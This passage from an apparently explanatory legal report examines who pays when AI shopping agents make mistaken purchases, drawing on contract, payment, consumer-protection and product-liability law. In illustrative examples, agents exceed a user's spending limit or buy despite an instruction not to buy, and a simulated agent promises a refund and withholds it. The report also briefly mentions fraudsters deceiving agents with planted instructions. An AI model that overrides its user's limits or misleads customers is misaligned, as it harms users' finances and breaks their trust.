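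The rules also differ on how a shop's ignorance of a mistake should affect the sale. The Singapore majority and the UN drafters let a shop rely on an order if it had no reason to suspect a mistake. This protects sellers who have already shipped the goods and lets shops accept agents' orders without investigating each one. It also means that a user who gave the agent strict, careful limits may still have no defence against the shop, because those limits were never visible outside the agent.

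### Target's terms

Retailers can try to use their own terms to bind customers to an agent's purchases. Tech Newsday's *Target says customers are liable for purchases by its AI assistant* (2026) reports that Target changed its terms on 22 March 2026 so that any order placed by its Gemini-powered shopping assistant counts as authorised by the customer. Target does not guarantee that the assistant "will act exactly as you intend in all circumstances" and expects customers to review everything it does, including completed purchases. Customers can still return or exchange the goods under Target's standard policy.

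Such terms matter only if the customer has agreed to them. In *Godun v. JustAnswer LLC*, a US federal appeals court applied California law to a website that linked to its terms of service but did not ask users to confirm separately that they agreed. The judges found that no contract existed on those terms. A site must give reasonably conspicuous notice of its terms, and the customer must do something that clearly shows agreement. If a retailer adds a clause about AI purchases to a long page of existing terms without drawing attention to it, the clause may not bind its customers.

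If the clause does bind customers, it may change the result considerably. If the assistant is the retailer's own, as Tech Newsday describes it, Target deploys it, controls its settings and profits from the sale. Under the factors in the UN guide, a court might well find that Target has the stronger link to a mistaken order. Target's software would also have received the $60 limit directly, so Target could less easily claim that it had no reason to know about the limit. Under the clause, neither argument would help the customer, because every order counts as the customer's own. The UN model law would allow such a clause between businesses, because Articles 7 and 8 apply only if the parties have not agreed otherwise. In a consumer contract, the clause would still have to comply with consumer protection law.

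The US error rule sets a firmer limit because, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out, companies cannot contract out of it. A customer who makes a slip when instructing Target's assistant is dealing with another party's electronic agent, which is the situation section 10 covers. If the customer types $600 instead of $60 and the assistant buys without showing the order first, the customer should be able to undo the purchase regardless of the terms. If the assistant misreads a correct instruction, the customer has made no error in the ordinary sense and would need to rely on the broad reading of section 10 or the law of mistake.

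Unfair-terms law applies more generally. Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. EU law uses essentially the same test. According to CMS, a term excluding all of a provider's liability to consumers would be unenforceable, and narrower limits on liability must generally be fair and transparent. US courts can refuse to enforce an unconscionable term, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that a disclaimer placing all responsibility on the user may be open to challenge on that ground.

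A British retailer with the same clause would have a reasonable defence in version A. Buying the wrong cartridges is a familiar risk of shopping, and a customer who can return them loses little. The clause is harder to justify in version B. The customer gave the retailer's own assistant a clear limit, the retailer could have blocked any order above it with a simple check, and the clause makes the customer responsible for the retailer's failure to do so. Target's return policy weakens the case that the clause is unfair, because the customer can get the $240 back. The clause would be most open to challenge if the assistant exceeded a limit to buy something the customer could not return under the policy.

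## Refunds, payment disputes and records of consent

A user who is bound by an agent's purchase may still get the money back. In the EU and the UK, consumers can cancel most online orders within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. Elsewhere they depend mainly on the shop's returns policy. Consumers can also ask their card issuer for a chargeback, or claim that the payment was unauthorised. The shop normally pays for a cancellation, return or chargeback, and the bank or other payment firm normally pays for an unauthorised payment.

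A user who wants to cancel needs only the order itself as evidence. But a dispute over the payment may depend on what the user told the agent, and usually neither the shop nor the bank has a record of that.

### Cancellation and returns

The EU's Consumer Rights Directive and the UK's Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013 give users the same 14-day right to cancel. The user does not have to give a reason, so nobody needs to decide whether the agent misread its instructions. The seller must refund the price and the standard delivery charge, but may wait until the goods come back or the user proves they were sent. The user normally pays the return postage. In version A of the ink example, a user who pays $8 to return the wrong cartridge gets back $55. In version B, the user gets back $240 but pays to post a printer. Someone who has used the printer for a week can still cancel, but the seller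 may deduct the loss in value from the refund.

The right of withdrawal does not cover purchases from private individuals, hotel bookings and event tickets for fixed dates, made-to-order goods or food that spoils quickly. It also ends for a download if the consumer agrees to immediate supply and acknowledges losing the right. An agent might tick the box for both just to complete the order. If its click counts as the user's, the user loses the right without knowing it. Since June 2026, EU shops have had to offer a cancellation function on their websites, which an agent could use to reverse its own mistake.

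US federal law gives no general right to cancel an online purchase. The shop's policy determines whether the user can return an opened cartridge, how long they have and who pays the postage.

The 14-day right protects users well against versions A and B, but it places the cost on a shop that did nothing wrong. The shop has to process the return and may have to resell the printer as opened. Sellers already accept this from human shoppers, but if agents order the wrong thing more often than people do, sellers will have a reason to raise prices or block agents.

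### Chargebacks

A cardholder starts a chargeback by giving the card issuer a reason for the dispute. The issuer passes the dispute through the card network to the shop's bank, which takes the money back from the shop. The shop can contest this with evidence, such as the order record and proof of delivery. If the two banks cannot agree, the network decides.

Accepted reasons for a chargeback include goods that never arrived, goods that differ from their description, counterfeits, and unauthorized use of the card. Neither major card network has published a dispute code for agents' purchases, according to TinyFish's newsletter *Market Pulse*. A user therefore has to fit the complaint into an existing category. This is difficult in versions A and B because the cartridge and the printer match the shop's description. They differ only from what the user asked the agent to buy, and the shop never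 saw that request. Version C is much easier because the ink is counterfeit. In version D, the user got the right ink at the advertised price, and a high price is not a reason for a chargeback.

Credit card law adds some protection. In the US, a cardholder can dispute a charge in writing if the goods did not match the contract, and can withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates. In the UK, section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act makes the issuer jointly liable for a seller's breach of contract or misrepresentation if the item cost more than £100 and no more than £30,000. Section 75 does not help the ink user. The counterfeit cartridge is too cheap to qualify, and although the printer is expensive enough, the shop that sold it did not break any promise.

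The payment method also determines who is out of pocket during a dispute. Coyle's *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing*, an analysis of UK payment law for Oxford's law faculty, points out that credit card issuers commonly suspend or reverse the charge while they investigate. Someone who paid by debit card or bank transfer has already handed over the money and has to try to get it back.

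### Payments that exceed the user's instructions

Suppose the user in version B cannot return the printer and tells the bank, "I never authorised $240." The user gave the agent access to the account, but only to spend up to $60 on ink.

For debit cards and bank accounts in the US, Regulation E limits a consumer's loss from unauthorised transfers to $50 if the consumer promptly reports a stolen card or login. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the card or login, unless the consumer had already told the bank that this person was no longer allowed to use it. Under the official commentary, the consumer is fully liable if a family member or co-worker exceeds the authority the consumer gave them.

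The user in the ink example loses the dispute whichever way the AI agent is viewed. If the agent is the user's tool, the user initiated the payment. If the provider initiated it, the provider did so with access the user had given it. Setting a clear $60 limit doesn't change this, but any payments the agent makes after the user tells the bank to cut it off are unauthorised.

The US rule for credit cards also caps the cardholder's loss at $50, but only if the person who used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority to use it. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a cardholder lent his card to a business associate and told him to charge no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300. An Alabama appeals court held that the cardholder had authorised the use by handing over the card voluntarily, regardless of any limit the two men had agreed. The court feared that otherwise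 dishonest cardholders could let friends overspend and then refuse to pay.

The ink user's position is similar. The best argument for treating it differently is that an issuer can now receive a machine-readable spending limit and decline a payment that exceeds it. If the issuer had the $60 limit and still approved $240, the case for making the user pay is weaker. No court appears to have ruled on this.

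Under UK and EU law, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented in the form agreed with the payment firm. Coyle explains that consumers usually give this consent when they enter a PIN or scan a fingerprint, even if an AI system chose the goods. A user who approves the printer purchase with a fingerprint has therefore authorised the payment.

When the agent pays alone, whether the payment is authorised depends on what the user and the payment firm agreed. If a wallet company agreed to make payments of up to $60, a $240 payment falls outside the user's consent, and the company must refund it unless it can show fraud or gross negligence by the user. If the limit appears only in the user's chat with the agent, and the bank's terms let it accept any instruction sent through the user's login, the payment is probably authorised. The payment firm has the burden of proof. It must generally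 also refund a payment if it did not apply strong customer authentication (typically two independent checks, such as a phone and a fingerprint) when the law required it. Decisions of the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service suggest that if a user gives someone unrestricted access to a card and PIN, that person's payments may count as authorised, though Coyle notes that complaints often succeed when the pattern of payments looks like fraud.

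Another European rule could help even if the payment was authorised. For payments initiated through the seller, as card payments generally are, the payer can claim a refund within eight weeks if the authorisation did not state the exact amount and the payment was higher than the payer could reasonably have expected. As with the contract, the outcome depends on whether the agent's click counts as the user's. If it does, the authorisation was for exactly $240 and the rule does not apply. If the user's original request is the authorisation instead, version B seems to qualify.

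### What banks tell their customers

Several large US banks have addressed agents in their terms. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* says that from 24 November 2026, requests sent through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". Faisal (2026), in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, quotes a firmer clause from the full agreement, under which an agent's transactions "are deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you". Customers must also revoke an agent's access themselves, keep evidence that they did so, and accept responsibility for what it does until they notify the bank. 송 (2026), in the South Korean news report *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*, writes that Citi's terms make the customer responsible even if someone hacks the agent.

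A bank cannot use its terms to take away rights under Regulation E, and Wells Fargo's clause applies "subject to applicable law or regulation". The clause changes little when an agent merely overspends, because Regulation E already leaves that loss with the customer. Citi's clause on hacking is more doubtful. If a thief steals a login from the agent's provider and empties a personal account, the customer should keep the statutory protection because they never authorized the thief. Business accounts lack this protection, so their owners depend much more on the wording of the terms.

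California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses to customers who let agents into their accounts (PYMNTS, *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers*, 2026). At a banking conference in November, an enforcement attorney from New York argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026). Neither the inquiry nor the attorney's argument changes the law, but the inquiry could lead the banks to change their terms.

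### When a fraudster deceives the agent

A fraudster may be able to get the agent to pay without the user's login, by using a false listing or a planted instruction. Suppose the dishonest seller in version C asks for a bank transfer, the agent sends $55 and the ink never arrives. The user cannot ask for a chargeback because the agent did not pay by card.

In the UK, a human victim would often get this money back. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim, and the sending and receiving firms split the cost equally. Lawyers call this authorised push payment fraud because the victim approved the payment, but the scheme compensates victims because they were deceived into approving it.

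Coyle argues that this scheme fits agents badly. When an agent pays a fraudster, the payment may be legally authorised even though the user exercised no meaningful judgement at the time. The scheme's main concepts also depend on the victim being human. One question is whether someone deceived the consumer, who may have been asleep while the agent read the listing. A firm can also refuse reimbursement if the consumer was grossly negligent. If the agent clicked past the bank's scam warning, someone has to decide whether that was the user's negligence, the agent's error or neither.

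One answer would be to treat the agent's mind as the user's, so that deceiving the agent counts as deceiving the user. This would be consistent with treating the agent's clicks as the user's. But the user would then also be responsible for the agent's carelessness, and could lose the refund if the agent ignored an obvious warning. It might be fairer to judge users by what they personally did, such as giving an agent unlimited access to a savings account. Coyle expects that, without reform, consumers and payment firms will bear losses that autonomous systems cause.

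### What a signed mandate records

Many of these disputes would be easier to settle if someone could prove what the user had allowed. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for this purpose in September 2025, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets authentication standards, is now developing it further. The protocol uses two kinds of signed mandate. A checkout mandate, sent to the shop, covers what the agent may buy. A payment mandate, sent to the payment firms, covers how much the agent may pay and from which account. Each mandate starts as an "open" set of conditions and becomes "closed" once it refers to a particular basket.

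The table follows an ink order that the agent completes while the user is away, based on AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*.

| Record | Who signs it | When | Contents in the ink example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open mandates | The user | Before the agent shops | An ink cartridge, at most $60, from this card |
| Checkout | The shop | When the basket is ready | One cartridge for $55, delivered |
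| Closed mandates | The agent | After it accepts the basket | Approval of that basket and of the $55 payment |
| Receipts | The shop and its payment processor | After they accept or reject the order | Order accepted, $55 paid |

If the user is present for the purchase, they see the finished basket and sign the closed mandates themselves. If the user will be absent, AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires the agent to repeat back its understanding of what to buy, which the user then approves with a check such as a fingerprint. A shop that is unsure whether it can meet the request can require the user to return and confirm.

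The user signs on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code instead of a language model, so the agent cannot alter what appears there. The open mandates name the agent's cryptographic key, which stops another agent from using them. The closed mandates contain a fingerprint of the shop's basket, a short code that changes if anyone alters the price or the product. The agent may reuse its open mandates for another basket only if the previous basket was rejected, which should prevent it from buying the same cartridge twice.

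The shop checks the basket against the conditions in the checkout mandate, and the payment firms check the payment against theirs. The payment firms would therefore reject the order in version B, and the user would have nothing to dispute. If a firm approved the order anyway, the record would show which firm had failed to apply the limit.

In a dispute, an investigator recalculates the fingerprints and checks that the mandates, basket and receipts belong together. If they do, the records are evidence of what the user and each company saw. AP2 does not specify who wins the dispute or how long anyone must keep the records.

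Two details of the design could matter in court. The budget is in the payment mandate, which goes to the payment firms, so the shop may never learn it. That would weaken a user's argument under the UN model law that the shop should have known the order was unexpected. The protocol also lets companies rely on a list of trusted agent providers instead of a signature made with the user's credential. If the user's complaint is against the provider, a record the provider vouched for is weaker evidence than one only the user could have signed.

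### Why a valid record can describe the wrong purchase

Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The provider has a record of the instruction, the retailer has an order from the user's account, and the payment service has the charge. All three records are accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task. The retailer may have received a valid access token that the user approved weeks earlier, but it did not receive the instruction not to buy.

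AP2 would prevent this particular purchase if the shop and payment firms insisted on a mandate, since the user would not have signed one. It does not solve the more common problem of an agent that misunderstands what to buy. The agent decides what the user wants before it writes the mandate's contents, and the specification does not cover how it decides. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues therefore note that these protocols provide strong evidence of the facts the parties sign, but not that the basket matched the user's request.

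In version A, the agent might ask the user to approve "one cartridge, model 304, at most $60". The printer takes model 305, but the user doesn't remember the number and signs the mandate. The agent then buys a 304, and every check succeeds. The mandate helps the shop because it proves that the user approved the wrong model. According to the documentation of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a protocol for orders between agents and shops, the checkout mandate is meant to protect the business.

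The provider could reduce this problem by keeping the user's original words with the mandate, so an investigator can compare the two. Fortune proposes this, along with a check before each action and records that reveal any later change. The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It would not expressly require a chain of evidence linking the user's instruction to the shop's and payment service's records.

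Even the user's original words may not settle a dispute. "Reorder ink" does not specify a model. In version D, the user's words, the mandate and the basket all match, but none of them shows that the same ink cost $35 elsewhere or that the provider earned a commission.

### Card-network rules and the banks' warning

Visa issued rules for agents' purchases on 18 April 2026. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) describes them as a framework for automated buying based on predetermined criteria. According to TinyFish, the rules hold cardholders responsible for payments their agents initiate. They also require that the cardholder define the payment instructions and that order confirmations be kept for 120 days. These records show what the agent bought but not how it interpreted the instructions.

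Visa also offers passkeys, a login method that typically uses a fingerprint or face scan, to link each agent payment to a verified user and an explicit instruction. This should make it harder for a stranger's agent to use someone's card. It may also make it harder for the cardholder to deny having authorised a purchase, because the issuer can point to the passkey and the instruction. Mastercard has drafted its own specification for signed records, called Verifiable Intent.

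Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* names American Express as the only credit card provider that covers incorrect purchases by AI. It doesn't give the terms of this cover, so cardholders would need to check what counts as incorrect. An order for the wrong printer cartridge might qualify, but an order for overpriced ink probably would not.

In September 2026, six banks warned that shopping agents could increase fraud (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks*). They included NatWest, Bank of America, ING, ASB Bank and Capital One, according to a Reuters story summarised in 金融界's *美银等多家银行警告：“AI 代购”或增加诈骗、欺诈和数据隐私泄露风险* (2026). The banks found that consumers were interested in agents but worried about wrong purchases, overspending and scams, and did not know whether they would be protected or whom to ask for help. They also warned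 that agents might ask for card details and type them into shops' websites, or steer users towards payment methods with weaker protection.

The second risk is that a user who lets an agent pay from a cryptocurrency wallet instead of a credit card may lose the right to a chargeback without noticing. The provider may prefer the wallet because it costs less. Cards do give users more protection, although banks also have their own interest in keeping purchases on them.

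The banks want agents to disclose their involvement in a transaction and make their decisions more transparent. They also want safeguards for customer data, and systems that work together so shoppers and merchants can choose among them. Disclosure would help a bank recognise an agent's payment, but it would not determine who pays for a mistake. By late November, Bank of America was among the banks telling customers they were responsible for what agents did with their logins, according to Faisal. Pizzolato (2026), in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?*, notes that payment companies were already moving ahead with the technology when the banks published their principles.

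### What shops need to publish

A mandate's limits are useful only if someone can compare them with the shop's terms. In a pilot study of merchants' websites, De Valois-Franklin and colleagues tested whether this is possible by checking, for each purchase, whether the site settled points such as the exact product, the full price, availability, the return terms, the seller's identity and how to complain. A clear "no refunds" passes because an agent can act on it. "Returns within 30 days, exceptions apply" fails, even in a machine-readable format, because it does not show whether the product being bought is an exception.

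The gaps they found were ordinary. An airline promised cancellation without penalty within 24 hours on one page and stated on another that part of the fare was not refundable. Unclear tax hid the full price at 137 of the 330 online merchants, and unclear shipping charges hid it at another 41. Such gaps can push a purchase over a small budget. A cartridge listed at $57 is within the $60 limit but costs $61.56 with 8% sales tax.

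The researchers also set out what each kind of evidence could prove afterwards.

| Evidence | What it can prove |
|---|---|
| The agent's own log | What the agent reports having seen |
| An offer signed by the shop | That the shop committed to these terms, but not that they are true |
| A copy of the page by an independent witness | That the shop displayed these terms at that time |
| The payment processor's record | The amount, seller, time and status of the payment |
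| A carrier's scan | That a delivery took place, and when |

No signed offer was observed before the point of purchase at the four merchants studied in depth. AP2 would fill this gap by requiring the merchant to sign the basket. But if the basket leaves out the return terms, the signature does not help a user who wants to return a printer.

The study has clear weaknesses. The researchers' company develops a system for settling agents' transactions and has a commercial interest in assessing merchants. When an AI model checked 192 of the automatic verdicts on prices and other terms, it agreed with only 62%, and the errors mostly made shops look worse than they were. The study also does not show that unclear terms lead to more disputes. A shop can fix most of the gaps in its terms by stating the tax, the delivery charge and the refund terms next to the price.

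### The ink order, route by route

The table assumes that the agent paid by card without asking for confirmation, that the user has not used the goods, and that the seller is honest except in version C.

| Route and who pays | A: wrong cartridge, $55 | B: printer, $240 | C: counterfeit ink | D: $58 ink sold elsewhere at $35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU or UK cancellation (shop) | Refund, less return postage | Refund, less return postage | Refund due, but the seller may not pay | Refund, less return postage |
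| Returns policy (shop) | Depends on the policy | Depends on the policy | Unreliable | Depends on the policy |
| Chargeback (shop) | Probably fails | Probably fails | Should succeed with proof | Fails |
| US unauthorised-payment rules (bank) | Fails | Probably fails | Fails | Fails |
| UK and EU payment rules (payment firm) | Fails | Arguable | Fails | Fails |
| Signed mandate with a $60 limit | Lets the order through | Blocks the order | Records what the seller promised | Lets the order through |

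Where a user lives matters most in versions A and B. A German user can return the printer without giving a reason. An American user whose shop refuses returns is likely to lose the whole $240, because neither the chargeback rules nor Regulation E takes the $60 limit into account. A mandate that blocks the order would help that user more than any of the refund routes.

The European right to cancel works even in version D. A user who pays $8 to return the $58 ink and buys it elsewhere for $35 spends $43 in total and saves $15. But the user has to discover the lower price within 14 days. The shop also bears costs from a return that the provider's steering caused, because none of these routes makes the provider pay.

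## What the companies behind an agent owe the consumer

When a German shopper returns the $240 printer from version B of the ink example, the shop bears the cost of a mistake that the provider's agent made. Making the provider pay is harder, because the shopper has to show that the provider broke a duty, and one wrong purchase doesn't prove that. Consumers are better placed when the agent belongs to the seller, because the law generally treats what the agent tells them as the seller's own statement.

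### Why a seller's intentions rarely matter

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits businesses from misleading or unduly pressuring consumers. A statement is misleading if it is false or likely to deceive the average consumer, and likely to affect a decision such as whether to buy, pay or cancel. Leaving out important information can also be misleading. The UK has similar rules in its Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against claims and omissions that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. A business can break any of these rules without meaning to deceive anyone.

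The EU's Court of Justice applied the directive strictly in a 2015 case about UPC, a Hungarian cable company. A customer who wanted to cancel asked when his paid period would end. UPC gave him the wrong date, and he had to pay about €18 for extra service. The court held that one wrong answer to one customer was a misleading practice, even though UPC had made an honest mistake and the customer could have found the right date himself. On that reasoning, a shop breaks the law if its chatbot gives a false refund deadline in even one conversation out of ten thousand and the customer is likely to rely on it.

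Intent does matter for a few practices. The directive bans bait and switch, for example, which means advertising a product at a certain price with the intention of selling a different one. If a shop's sales agent has learned by itself to offer printers to people who want ink, the shop may never have had that intention. But if the agent falsely tells those people that the ink is out of stock, the general ban on misleading statements still applies.

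The same ban would cover the refund that Claude Opus 4.6 promised and then withheld in Andon Labs' simulated vending business. It would make little difference if a real shop owner truthfully replied that nobody had told the agent to do this. The law is much less help against the high prices that pricing agents can sustain without an agreement, because a shop that advertises ink at $40 and charges $40 has misled nobody.

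### The UK guidance

In March 2026, the UK's consumer authority, the CMA, explained in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* that a business is responsible for what its AI agent does just as it is for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

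The guidance tells businesses to test an agent before using it, have people check its decisions regularly, and correct problems quickly. If an agent handles refunds, someone with suitable experience should check that it applies the right time limits and amounts, including any extended returns period the shop offers. Businesses should also tell customers that they are dealing with AI if knowing this might affect their decisions.

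An agent that gets a returns policy wrong may misinform everyone who asks about it, while a shop assistant who misremembers the policy misinforms only the customers they serve. The CMA therefore stresses correcting mistakes quickly when an agent deals with large numbers of people or with vulnerable customers. Its guidance is not itself law, but it indicates what the CMA will look for when it investigates.

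There is little enforcement to learn from so far. The CMA has only been able to fine businesses for breaking consumer law without going to court since April 2025, and the first cases it opened concerned hidden fees and pressure selling on websites. In India, Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues had seen no AI-related consumer cases in the courts by August (*AI and Consumer Rights in India*, 2026). They suggest that authorities lack the technical capacity to bring such cases and that consumers lack the awareness.

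### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a seller's chatbot comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt visited Air Canada's website in November 2022, on the day their grandmother died, to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot told Moffatt that passengers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page that contradicted it. Moffatt bought flights there and back for just over C$1,600 and applied for the reduced fare within a week. The airline later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but it did not refund the difference.

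In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there.

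Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which required proof that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and had carelessly given wrong information, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. Rivers accepted every point. He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded C$650.88, his estimate of the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the bereavement fares. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

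*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is a weak precedent. In a commentary titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the lawyer Barry Sookman calls the case a milestone but also an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Hedley, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), describes it as a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada also defended itself poorly, relying on contract terms it never submitted and giving the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used.

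Rivers therefore never had to decide how much testing is enough for a system that is usually right. A better-prepared company could show that it had tested its chatbot thoroughly and that errors were very rare, and this might defeat a negligence claim. The same evidence would not help much under the rule in the UPC case, where the company's care was irrelevant. EU countries must give consumers remedies for unfair practices, including compensation, though national law sets the conditions.

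### The quality of the provider's service

The provider of a buying agent owes duties to the user mainly under the contract for the agent, since it doesn't sell the ink and may have made no false statement about it. The EU's 2019 Digital Content Directive sets a quality standard for such contracts, and the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 has separate standards for digital content and services.

| How the law classifies the agent | What the provider owes | Does the user have to show carelessness? | Can the user claim the loss on a bad purchase? |
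|---|---|---|---|
| EU digital service | A service that matches the contract and what consumers can reasonably expect | No | Depends on national law |
| UK digital content, if paid for | Satisfactory quality, fit for purpose and as described | No | Yes, if the loss was foreseeable |
| UK service | Reasonable care and skill | Yes | Yes, if the loss was foreseeable |

An agent that runs on the provider's computers and shops on request looks more like a service than a downloaded program. If UK courts treat it as a service, a British user will have to prove carelessness, which an EU user would not have to do.

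The EU standard depends on what is normal for services of the same type, which gives the provider an argument in version A, where the agent bought the wrong cartridge. If all agents sometimes buy the wrong thing, one that does so occasionally may still meet the standard. The best model that Du and colleagues tested passed only 57.1% of their shopping tasks, although the standard should rise as agents improve. The argument is much weaker in version B. A simple check would enforce the $60 limit, so a user who enters it in a field provided for that purpose can reasonably expect it to work.

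EU law also makes it hard for a provider to lower the standard with a general warning that AI can make mistakes. The provider must tell the consumer which specific feature falls short of what is normal, and the consumer must separately and expressly accept this. For a continuous service such as a subscription, the provider must prove that the service met the standard during the contract.

Winning on these points may bring the user little money. Under the directive, the provider first has to fix the service. If it fails to, the user can get back part of the price or end the contract. Someone who pays $20 a month for the agent might recover a few dollars of the subscription, but not the $240 spent on the printer. National law determines whether the user can claim the $240 as damages. In Germany they can in principle, unless the provider shows it was not at fault. A user who could have returned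 the printer will generally recover only what the return would have cost.

Consumers' legal protection when they use a free agent varies by country. The EU directive covers most services that consumers pay for with personal data instead of money, but the UK's rules on digital content generally require a payment. Kumar and colleagues point out that India's Consumer Protection Act excludes free services. American users have no comparable federal standard and rely mainly on the provider's contract, which may disclaim responsibility for the agent's purchases. Many US states also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses.

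### Proving carelessness when most orders go right

Suppose an agent places a million orders a month and gets 2% of them wrong, with an average loss of $20. Its users lose $400,000 a month on 20,000 wrong orders. The provider could use a second model to check every order, at 5 cents each, and catch 40% of the mistakes. The checks would cost $50,000 a month and prevent $160,000 in losses. US courts often judge care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, and by that test the provider would be careless to leave the checks out.

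An individual user also has to prove that the missing check caused their own loss, which in a civil case generally means showing that it more likely than not did. The check would have caught only 40% of the wrong orders, so any one of them would probably have gone through anyway. All 20,000 users could therefore lose their claims, even though the provider's carelessness caused 8,000 of the losses. If the check would have caught 60% of the wrong orders, all 20,000 users might win, including the 8,000 it would not have helped.

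Evidence about the particular order could produce a fairer result. The provider could rerun the order with the check switched on. A learned system may respond differently each time, so one rerun would prove little, but if the check stopped the order in 90 out of 100 reruns, the user would have a strong case. This evidence would be hard for the user to get, because the provider holds the records and may already have replaced the model. An expert to interpret the results would also cost far more than the $20 at stake.

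Users can prove some failures without statistics. If an agent spends $240 despite a $60 limit, it has failed at something ordinary software does reliably, and the user can show this with the instruction and the receipt. Version A is harder because even a careful provider's agent will sometimes misread a model number.

### What the provider advertised

A provider can also be liable for what it claimed about its agent. In the EU, advertising helps determine what consumers can reasonably expect, so an ambitious claim raises the quality standard the agent must meet. In the UK, what a business tells a consumer about a service becomes part of the contract if the consumer takes it into account when deciding to buy.

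US law requires companies to have evidence for factual claims before they make them. In 2025 the FTC took action against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found that the tool was only 53% accurate on general-purpose text. Workado accepted an order that bars it from making such claims without reliable evidence.

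A provider can advertise that its agent gets 98% of orders right if that is true, and a user whose order is among the other 2% has no grounds to complain about the advertisement. But a single case like version B is enough to disprove a promise that the agent "never goes over your budget". Providers therefore have a reason to promise convenience rather than accuracy, using slogans such as "shop smarter" that commit them to almost nothing.

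### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. It expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems and software that runs online. When courts judge whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning after release.

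The directive would also help shoppers prove a claim when they cannot inspect how an agent works. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that it is likely.

They seldom apply to a bad purchase, however, because the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. Property and data that people use only for work don't count. A person who has paid $240 for an unwanted printer has suffered a purely financial loss, which the directive leaves to other law. Kumar and colleagues note that India's product liability rules also exclude economic loss.

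The result changes if the purchase damages something. If the counterfeit ink in version C leaks and ruins the household's printer, the owner can claim for the printer, but not for the ink. The most obvious claim is against whoever made or imported the ink. An online marketplace can sometimes be liable too, if it presents the product as its own or fails to name a responsible company when asked. A claim against the agent's provider would be more speculative. The owner would have to argue that the agent was unsafe because it chose dangerous ink, and that this choice, as well as the ink, caused the damage.

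### A withdrawn directive and a barred excuse

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made claims based on carelessness easier to prove. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a duty of care, and the breach had probably influenced what an AI system did, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the system's action. In the example of the missing check, the provider would then have had to show that the order would have gone wrong anyway.

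The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October. Even if the directive had passed, it would not have covered contract claims, which are usually the kind a user has against a provider. For systems that EU law does not class as high-risk, such as an ordinary shopping agent, the presumption would have applied only if the court found the causal link excessively difficult to prove. Users would still have had to prove carelessness themselves.

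California has passed a narrower rule. *Civil Code section 1714.46*, enacted through *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts calls the rule "narrow but targeted" and says it took effect on 1 January 2026.

The law would stop a company from making the argument that Rivers attributed to Air Canada. It does not create a new claim, so the user of a buying agent still has to identify a duty that the provider broke. The provider can still argue that it did not cause the loss or could not have foreseen it. In the example of the missing check, a Californian provider could point out that the check would probably not have caught the user's order.

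The word "used" may also matter to consumers. A shop that sues a customer over an agent's order might invoke the same rule, because the customer has used AI too.

### The counterfeit ink

In version C, the seller is clearly liable because it lied about the ink and delivered something other than what it had promised. The user can claim a refund if they can find the seller, but a dishonest seller may have disappeared.

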